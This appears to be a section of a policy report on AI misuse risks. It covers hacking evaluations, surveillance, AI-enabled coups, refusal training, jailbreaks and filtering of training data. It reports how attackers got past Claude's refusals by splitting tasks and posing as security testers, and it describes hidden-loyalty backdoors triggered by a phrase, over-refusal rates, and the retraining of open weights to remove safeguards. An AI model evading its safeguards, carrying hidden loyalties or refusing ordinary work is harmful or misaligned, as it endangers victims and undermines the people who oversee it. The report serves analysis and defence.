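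Mythos 5.2 was tested on research projects, which were harder to pass than question sets. Participants had 16 hours to complete the projects with the model, some on viruses that infect bacteria and others on rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at computation and searching the literature but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

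Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model has not reached CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't specified what result would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that its method would catch a sudden step before it happened. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses.

His doubt seems justified. If poor judgement keeps the feasibility scores down, they could stay low through several releases and then jump once a model, or an expert working with it, supplies better judgement. The estimate of time saved is already rising quickly, but there is no agreement on what level would be dangerous. A company could set that level before each test, and it could apply CB-2 safeguards early when the result is close to it, as Anthropic does at CB-1.

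### The same skill in attack and defence

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what the owner didn't intend. Attackers and defenders both find vulnerabilities by studying a system, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. An attacker then writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders often write exploits too, to check that the flaw is real and that their repair works.

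The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of its own research platform for security flaws. They found and fixed several problems, including an unnoticed cloud setting that let attackers impersonate other users. A model trained to refuse such work would not have helped find that setting.

It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, cites the warning that defenders must fix everything while attackers need only one success. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concludes that if a model keeps finding flaws as long as someone pays for it, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers do.

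Defenders have some advantages in that contest. They can usually read their own source code and search it before release, and repairing a flaw stops every attacker who relied on it. In an invented example, a program has 20 flaws, the defender's model has a 90% chance of finding each one, and an attacker's model has a 30% chance of finding each one the defender missed. The attacker then has about a 46% chance of finding at least one. If the defender's model catches 99% of flaws, that chance falls to about 6%. A slightly better search therefore makes a large difference, but only to organisations that run it and install the repairs.

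### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

AISI tests hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over by itself. The Last Ones is a range with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. Within eight months, AISI had built a much harder range, and two models had completed it.

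| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, which involves industrial systems | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
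| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The spring ranges were easy targets in some respects, because their builders had planted weaknesses in them, nobody was defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a second measure, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

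Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research, is closer to a well-protected company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

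The test conditions limit what we can conclude from these results. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. They effectively started as an intruder who already had a foothold. The network had automated security controls but no staff to notice an attack and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

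So the result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can find its own way through a carefully secured network once it has a foothold, which real attackers often gain with a stolen password, but not that it could get into a real company from outside and stay undetected. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, describes another test, which used real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

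OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. AISI's result supports the rating mainly on the second criterion, since nobody told the models how to get in.

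In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models, which anyone can run, four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which got roughly as far as the slightly older Opus 4.5.

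That gap can look wide at any one time. In the same month, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, while top US models averaged 76.2%. But the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became public in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new, better-protected ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one.

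### Break-ins and extortion with AI agents

The best-documented real cases come from Anthropic, which could read what the attackers asked its model to do. In an August 2025 threat report, the company described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions. Claude helped the criminal break in and choose which data to take. It also used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

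In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more automated case, in which a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into only a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. The group got around Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences.

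Claude's errors also hindered its operators. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. More accurate models would reduce this obstacle to attacks.

In both cases, Anthropic could see the conversations but not everything that happened on the victims' networks. Outside security researchers complained that the November report included too few technical traces to check it. Anthropic also has some interest in making attacks sound impressive, because it sells AI for defence. But both reports describe failures of its own safeguards, which it had an interest in playing down.

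The extortion case is the clearer sign of uplift, since Anthropic found a single operator doing what would normally need a team. In the espionage case, AI mostly saved labour for an already capable state group, which would let it attack more targets with the same staff. Neither case shows exactly how much uplift AI provided, because extortion gangs and state hackers succeeded long before they had AI.

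Stronger models have not yet caused an obvious disaster. According to Epoch AI, a research group, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, criminals need time to adopt new tools, and victims may not discover a theft for months.

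### How strict a guardrail should be

Cyberattacks happen every day, and a provider can learn from them which safeguards failed. Attempts to kill many people with a pathogen are so rare that a provider has almost no failures to learn from. It has to base its biological guardrails on trials and expert judgement, despite the doubts described above.

The three kinds of attack also differ in how much harm they could do at worst. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. A cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid could also kill people. Covid-19 killed millions without anyone intending it, and an engineered pandemic could do the same. The worst chemical attack would be much less deadly than the worst contagious disease, because its effects would normally stay in one place.

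It is also easier to repair damaged computer systems than to immunise a population. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, though its customers may take much longer to install the fix. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had already fixed the main flaw that the malware used to spread. Even the exceptionally fast development of Covid-19 vaccines took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to the first authorisation by a Western regulator.

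A simple calculation shows how these differences affect a guardrail. Let *m* be the share of people making a request who mean harm, *u* the added chance that an answer leads one of them to a successful attack, *H* the damage from that attack and *B* the average benefit of answering. When *m* is small, refusing makes sense if

*m* × *u* × *H* > *B*.

The following numbers are invented.

| Request | *m* | *u* | *H* | Expected harm per answer | *B* |
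|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed help with a dangerous pathogen | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $10 | $5 |
| Finding a flaw in some code | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $200,000 | $2 | $5 |
| Taking over a large company's network | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1,000 | $50 |
| The same, for a security firm the provider has checked | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 | $50 |

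The provider should refuse the pathogen request even though almost everyone who makes it is honest. It should help find the flaw, even though malicious users are 10,000 times as common among people who ask for that, because each attack does limited damage and most of the answers help someone repair something. It should refuse to help strangers take over a whole network, but it should help a security firm that does so to test its clients' defences. How strict the provider is about cybersecurity therefore has to depend on the task and the customer, and one way to do this is to vet defenders before giving them access.

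The pathogen result depends heavily on guesses. If *u* were ten times smaller, the expected harm would be $1 and the provider should answer. Since nobody knows *u* to within a factor of ten, a cautious provider will refuse, but it should keep the refusal narrow. Refusing detailed help with a few dangerous agents would barely affect most biologists, while refusing all help with virology would also block work on vaccines. Providers could apply the same approach to chemistry, with somewhat less weight on the worst case.

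A cyber guardrail that is too strict can cause harm. If a model refuses to check a hospital's software for flaws, any flaws remain until someone else finds them, perhaps with an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

The delay a guardrail creates is also more useful in cybersecurity than in biology. If a comparable open-weight model appears four to seven months after a guarded one, defenders with early access can use those months to find and repair flaws. AISI measured that gap only for hacking, so it may be longer or shorter in biology. Either way, a few months is too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, let alone prepare for a pathogen nobody has identified. A delay in biology helps mainly if governments use it for defences that work against many diseases, such as stockpiles of good masks and checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

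## Mass surveillance and seizure of power

Hackers and poisoners have to get past a provider's guardrails, but a government that watches its own population may be the provider's customer or run its own model. A company that builds a powerful model controls the guardrails itself.

### Watching a suspect and watching everyone

Targeted surveillance begins with a suspicion about a particular person or organisation. Emmerson (2014), then the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, used this to distinguish it from mass surveillance in *UN Report on Human Rights and Terrorism*. When surveillance is targeted, a judge or official can ask whether the evidence against the suspect justifies the intrusion. In mass surveillance, an agency collects or searches the records of people it has no reason to suspect, so a judge can only ask whether the system as a whole is justified. Emmerson argued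 that human rights law requires states to at least explain publicly what benefits such a system brings.

Surveillance is targeted when police track one suspected bomber's phone, and it is mass surveillance when a ministry stores the movements of every phone in the country in case they become useful. A request for data on every phone that was near a bank during a robbery is harder to classify, because the crime is specific but nearly all the phones belong to innocent people.

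In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which reveals what they say. Phones and payment cards made surveillance cheap long ago. Spying remained expensive because someone had to listen to the conversations, but language models can now do that work.

### Records that nobody had time to read

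Governments already hold or can buy far more records than their staff can read. The writer Patrick McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that American banks send the Treasury about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year, and that officials read almost none of them. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 370 full-time analysts. A rich government could afford that, but it would be harder to connect each report with the movements, purchases and messages of the person it concerns.

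The law often permits the collection of surveillance data. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over seven days of location data, and in June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. But Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) explains that agencies buy data from commercial brokers and maintain that the warrant rule doesn't cover purchases. US Special Operations Command, for example, reportedly bought location data that came from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

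Older software joined such datasets through shared identifiers, like a phone number. Language models can also recognise people by the content and style of their writing. In recent studies that Just Security cites, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. An analyst can also search by trait instead of name, for example by asking who in the data is likely to join a protest.

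AI weakens privacy rules that assume a person types in a name. Under Section 702, a US law for spying on foreigners abroad, agencies also pick up Americans' messages, and they must record each search for a particular American. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that a model asked who is organising a protest can find an American without anyone entering that person's name. The rules had already failed to stop the FBI from searching this data for people arrested at protests and for political donors. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027 under earlier court approvals, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*.

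### How much labour AI saves

During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. At that rate, keeping files on all of today's roughly 260 million American adults would require about 3.9 million agents, about three times the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces.

Now suppose a language model does the reading. The price below comes from *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The other assumptions are invented.

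| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Each adult's records for a year come to 500,000 tokens | 130 trillion tokens |
| The model costs $0.10 per million tokens | $13 million |
| It flags one adult in 1,000 | 260,000 people |
| An analyst spends two hours on each flagged person and works 1,800 hours a year | About 290 analysts |

The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the Army's agents also infiltrated protest groups, and the $13 million doesn't cover buying the data or building the system. But even ten times that amount would be small for a national government. Nearly all the remaining labour is checking the flags, which a government that doesn't care about mistakes can skip.

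Patel estimates that a model could look at one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American cameras for about $30 billion a year, or roughly $300 per camera. Watching one camera around the clock would take people 8,760 hours a year, more than four full-time jobs. Patel expects the model's cost to fall tenfold every year. Even if it falls much more slowly, cost will not prevent this kind of surveillance for long.

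The model would make many mistakes, but these would do little to protect citizens. A mistaken flag can put someone on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge. People who know that a machine reads everything may also censor themselves, however accurate it is.

### Documented surveillance and repression

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Xinjiang and predates today's chatbots. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combined personal data from many sources and flagged people for behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. In 2020 the organisation analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from the region's Aksu prefecture, whom the system had flagged, and found strong signs that most had done nothing illegal. Repression on this scale therefore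 does not require a language model, although the system did depend on many police to collect information and question people.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by Uyghurs the authorities considered high-risk. A second user asked for plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT gave them only public information.

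OpenAI banned these users. It could not confirm that either tool existed or that a government had used one, and it saw signs of individual use rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. The cases are therefore good evidence of what some officials or contractors wanted. They don't do much to show that ChatGPT increased their ability to carry out surveillance, because it helped with the paperwork, and comparing bookings with police records mostly takes an ordinary database and access to both sets of records.

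Democracies use such tools too, but little about their use is public. In early 2025 the US government reportedly used AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students in an effort called "Catch and Revoke". *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, concludes that intelligence agencies probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The group had to infer much of this from leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches. This indirect evidence supports its complaint about secrecy better than it supports any estimate of how much the agencies use AI.

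### The argument that AI makes coups easier

Surveillance can help rulers keep power, and AI might also help someone take it. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, and a self-coup is one by a leader already in office. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group succeed at either. Their central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

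1. Rulers, and those who want to overthrow them, have needed many people to cooperate.
2. Those people can refuse.
3. AI systems can replace them.
4. Therefore a check on the seizure of power disappears.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how governments depend on their police, spies and soldiers, who can overthrow a ruler or simply let others do it. Coup plotters, however, need only a few loyal units, as long as the rest of the army stays in barracks. Research discussed in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) suggests that units obey partly according to who seems to be in control, so plotters still need enough helpers to look like the winners.

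**People can refuse to use force.** Patel gives the example of the East German border guards who did not shoot when crowds came to the Berlin Wall in 1989. In Beijing the same year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the army imprisoned him and cleared the streets anyway. One person's refusal is seldom enough unless it also exposes the plan in time to stop it.

The number of people involved in a plot matters most for the risk of exposure. Suppose each person who knows of a plot has an independent 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that none of *n* people reveals it is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 people and 82% for 20. Real conspirators don't act independently, since fear or courage spreads among them, but a plot with 20 members is still much easier to keep secret than one with 1,000.

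The premise that AI can replace a ruler's officers is the weakest one today. A model can write plans, search files, break into computer networks and produce propaganda, but it can't arrest a judge or guard a television station. No army has enough robots to hold a capital city. Models also run in data centres that need electricity, spare parts and technicians. Someone could cut off any of these, so a ruler who replaces officers with AI may end up depending on a supplier instead.

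Davidson and his co-authors focus mostly on later systems and more automated armies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to take over such an army, including cyberattacks and hidden instructions planted by insiders. Even with an automated army, plotters would have to trust their machines. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* objected that anyone who lets AI seize power for them makes it easy for the AI to keep that power, because they can't easily use other people to control it.

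Even if all three premises hold, the check on power would weaken rather than disappear, at least while several companies have models of similar ability. Courts, regional governments and rival security services would remain, and they can use AI too. To seize power, a small group would need much better AI than its opponents, or would have to act before they could respond. For this reason, Davidson et al. treat exclusive access to powerful systems as a separate danger.

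The argument that AI could help someone seize power is more convincing for a slow self-coup, in which an elected leader gradually takes more power, than for a military coup. Research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* finds that democracies now erode more often through self-coups than through classic coups. Such a leader already commands the police and would not need robot soldiers. AI could find opponents, draft decrees and do the work of civil servants who would have resigned. No known coup has succeeded because of AI, so the argument rests on its logic and on historical comparisons.

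### Insiders at an AI company

An AI company's own leaders might have the best access to its models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's next model before its release. They could use it for planning or hacking while outsiders don't know it exists.

They could also secretly train it to serve a particular person's interests, which is called a hidden loyalty. Suppose a company sells a model to the army, the tax office and the courts. The model works normally for years, until a certain phrase makes it leak documents or delay orders to troops loyal to the government. Nobody has publicly documented such a plot. In a much cruder incident, Grok made claims about "white genocide", which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the behaviour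 was absurd, but a competent plotter would avoid such obvious signs.

### Why guardrails fit these users badly

Most guardrails are designed to stop users from misusing a model, on the assumption that the provider is trustworthy. A rule against illegal use doesn't restrain a government acting within its own law. In the United States, for example, buying location data without a warrant may be lawful, so the rule may not stop a model from analysing that data. A provider can set stricter terms, but Anthropic lost Pentagon work in 2026 after it refused to drop a contractual ban on mass domestic surveillance.

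The requests can also look harmless. A government can compare passenger lists with police records to find murder suspects, which is ordinary airport security, or to persecute Uyghurs. In either case, the model may be given only two columns of numbers to match. On a classified network, the provider may not see the request at all. Patel points out that a government can also switch to an open-weight model, which needs only to be good enough to take notes on a camera feed.

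If an AI company misuses its own model, its leaders can switch off the filters, retrain the model and read the monitoring reports before anyone else. Any effective check therefore has to involve people whom the leaders can't overrule.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to train models to refuse to help anyone, including their own developer, seize power unlawfully. The models would then refuse where the people they replace might have. Anthropic's constitution, a published document that describes how its Claude models should behave, compares such a refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters and applies it to requests from Anthropic as well.

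A model trained this way should refuse to plan the arrest of a supreme court. It would have more trouble deciding whether to give out the judges' home addresses, because their bodyguards need them too. Plotters can split a plan into such ambiguous requests, as the hackers who used Claude Code did with their attack. It is also unclear who decides what is unlawful once a leader has packed the courts. A model that readily overrules officials would itself be dangerous, so the refusal works best for flagrant cases. Insiders who can train a second version of the model can also leave the refusal out.

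Audits could look for hidden loyalties. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not inspect its weights or training data, failed. This suggests that auditors need such access, which companies rarely give outsiders. A determined insider would also hide an aim much more carefully than the researchers did, and an audit doesn't cover a different version that the company runs later. Auditors would therefore also need tamper-proof records of who trained and changed each model.

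The remaining proposal is to split control so that no small group can direct a powerful system alone. A company could require several people to approve changes to a model and log every use of unreleased systems. A government could buy military AI from several suppliers and give courts and legislatures access to models as capable as the executive's. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds the condition that no single coalition should be able to disable every means of recovery. Buying from three suppliers would not meet this condition if all their models ran in one data centre whose owner had joined the coalition.

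Splitting control of a model gives more people access to it, which creates more chances for someone to steal its weights. Keeping a dangerous model from terrorists means limiting access to a few people, but protecting against a coup requires that more institutions be able to use it. One compromise is to let courts and legislatures use the model through a monitored service without giving them the weights, but then someone outside the company and the executive branch has to control the power to cut off access.

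## Guardrails built into the model

A language model refuses a request when its training has made a refusal the most likely reply. It doesn't check the request against a list of forbidden subjects, though providers often run separate filters that do something similar. Developers can also try to keep dangerous information out of a model. Both guardrails are in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can try to undo them with further training.

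### How a model learns to refuse

Suppose a user asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. How the model replies depends on several stages of training.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At this point, it continues a question rather than really answering it, adding whatever text might plausibly follow, such as a safety leaflet, a forum argument or more questions. It has already learned chemistry, including both safety advice and recipes for dangerous substances.

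The developer then trains the model on example requests paired with suitable replies. One reply might explain which cleaning products not to mix, and another might decline to describe how to make a nerve agent. The model learns to respond in the same way, including to requests that the examples don't cover.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person or another model that applies written principles. Anthropic's Claude also uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training (Fortune, 2026). If the grader rewarded only caution, the model would learn to refuse everything, so developers reward helpfulness too.

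Some developers train a separate model for safety. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training two copies of the same pretrained model, one on general skills and the other only on following safety principles. The developers then used both as teachers for the final model.

Before release, testers try to make the model give harmful help and check that it still answers harmless questions. The developer can turn the failures into new training examples.

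All this training strongly inclines a model to follow its developer's written rules but does not guarantee that it will, even when a rule is absolute. Askell, Carlsmith and several colleagues warn in *Claude's Constitution*, which they wrote for Anthropic, that Claude might not always live up to the document. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its own rules, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

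### Refusing and answering safely

When a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same question. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude should tell them which products not to mix and why. A refusal could leave a parent who is cleaning the bathroom in danger, and it would hardly slow down a poisoner, because the information is easy to find, even on a bottle of bleach. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home.

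OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for model behaviour, distinguishes between levels of detail. A model may name the chemical components of methamphetamine and explain the drug's dangers, but it must not give quantities, temperatures or reaction times, even to a user who claims a historical interest.

Outright refusal still makes sense when even a general answer would help an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has a tiny sample of a pathogen and asks how to grow enough of it to infect people. Refusal also makes sense when the user reveals a harmful purpose. For example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says they want to kill their sister with it.

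A model's safe answers can still help people who mean harm. If a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the model should list them, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI accepts this risk, treating it as misuse by a human rather than misbehaviour by the model, and relies on its power to act against the user's account.

### What the published rules forbid outright

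Anthropic's constitution contains seven hard constraints, which no customer can switch off, and leaves most other decisions to Claude's judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. Its "root" rules override instructions from customers, and its "red-line principles" commit the company never to allow certain uses of its models. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions essentially the same.

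| Channel | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Hard constraint against serious uplift for weapons that could cause mass casualties | Red line; the 2025 root rules also forbid any practical steps |
| Cyberattacks | Hard constraints on code that could do significant damage and on serious uplift for attacks on critical infrastructure; judgement otherwise | Red line against creating cyber weapons |
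| Autonomous weapons | No hard constraint names them; judgement | No red line names them, but one covers war crimes and other violence |
| Manipulation | Judgement, with election disinformation as an example of illegitimate conduct | Red line against targeted or large-scale manipulation |
| Mass surveillance | Judgement, with surveillance of dissidents as an example of illegitimate conduct | Red line |
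| Seizure of power | Hard constraint for extreme and flagrant attempts; judgement otherwise | Red lines against undermining human autonomy and civic participation |

OpenAI's list looks stricter on surveillance and manipulation, but a model can respect a red line only if it can recognise the forbidden use. Anthropic's hard constraints have a similar limit, because they apply only when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it would be crossing one. Claude therefore has to use judgement on a borderline question from a chemist, even though the constraints cover the subject. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

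In March 2026 OpenAI argued against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's approach, but a model trained to use judgement may do better when no rule fits. The two companies may be moving closer on this, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgement in situations that instructions don't address.

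OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective. This addresses the risk of a secretly slanted assistant, described earlier, but it depends on OpenAI keeping its word, because it writes those instructions.

### Wrong refusals and jailbreaks

A model that refused every request would never give dangerous help, so a test of refusals is of little use unless it also includes harmless requests. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused 38% of them, and GPT-4 about 6%. The questions were meant to provoke mistakes, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer refusals. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests.

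That average is less reassuring for people whose normal work sounds dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 100 million harmless requests a day and refuses 0.1% of them, or 100,000. If toxicologists and security engineers send 1% of the requests but get half of the refusals, the model refuses one in 20 of their requests. Some of them will switch to a less careful model. Askell and Carlsmith treat overcaution as a real drawback and tell Claude never to assume an unhelpful answer is safe.

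Models also comply with requests they should refuse. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts at each harmful request, and got GPT-4o to give harmful answers to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Both models are now long out of date, but persistence still helps attackers. If a model wrongly complies with 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that rejects one wording will probably reject similar ones. But a wording that works will often work again, including for other people. Anthropic expects Claude to make some mistakes and relies on safeguards outside the model to catch some of them.

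### Removing dangerous knowledge

A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. Developers can filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data or try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open experiment on filtering training data for biological risks. They had a language model compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, and a simple program searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms. The strict version of the filter discarded all of these documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of them and kept those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

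Filtering whole documents out of the training data can discard an entire biology textbook because of one dangerous page. To avoid this, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments. Their models were too small to know much about weapons, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective; the resulting model was as bad as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

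| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters |
| What they removed | In the strict version, 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of documents from a later stage | Medical tokens |
| Effect on the target subject | About as strong as that of the best safeguards added after pretraining | Scores close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions |
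| Loss of general ability | None observed | None noticeable on other subjects |
| Resistance to retraining | Up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | 10 times that of a leading unlearning method |

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, even though some researchers had worried that a model would need to know about a danger to recognise requests it should refuse. Filtering also worked better on larger models. These findings are encouraging, but the leading models are far larger than any in the experiment, and the results for medicine may not hold for weapons.

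Unlearning is cheaper because the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. One method, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing but harmless text doesn't. However, the knowledge seems to remain in the model. According to Rathi and Radford, current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps, or weight adjustments, of hostile retraining.

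O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt. A search tool, which many AI products now have, could also supply it. Circuit breaking helped against supplied information, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined it with retraining. Filtering should still hinder beginners, who would have to find the right documents and know which ones to trust.

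A model may also infer what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models can piece together general knowledge from scattered hints, and leaves open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that passed the filter.

Removal also takes knowledge away from honest users, such as vaccine researchers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a possible compromise, in which developers train the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of it. They can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

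Governments could use the same methods to censor. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment techniques, points out that a simple keyword filter can remove a historical event from a model's training data. Users might not notice the gap, and no jailbreak would recover the missing information.

### Open-weight models

Refusal training gives open-weight models little protection, because users can retrain the models to stop refusing without the provider seeing it. O'Brien and colleagues report that retraining consistently undoes existing safeguards within several hundred steps.

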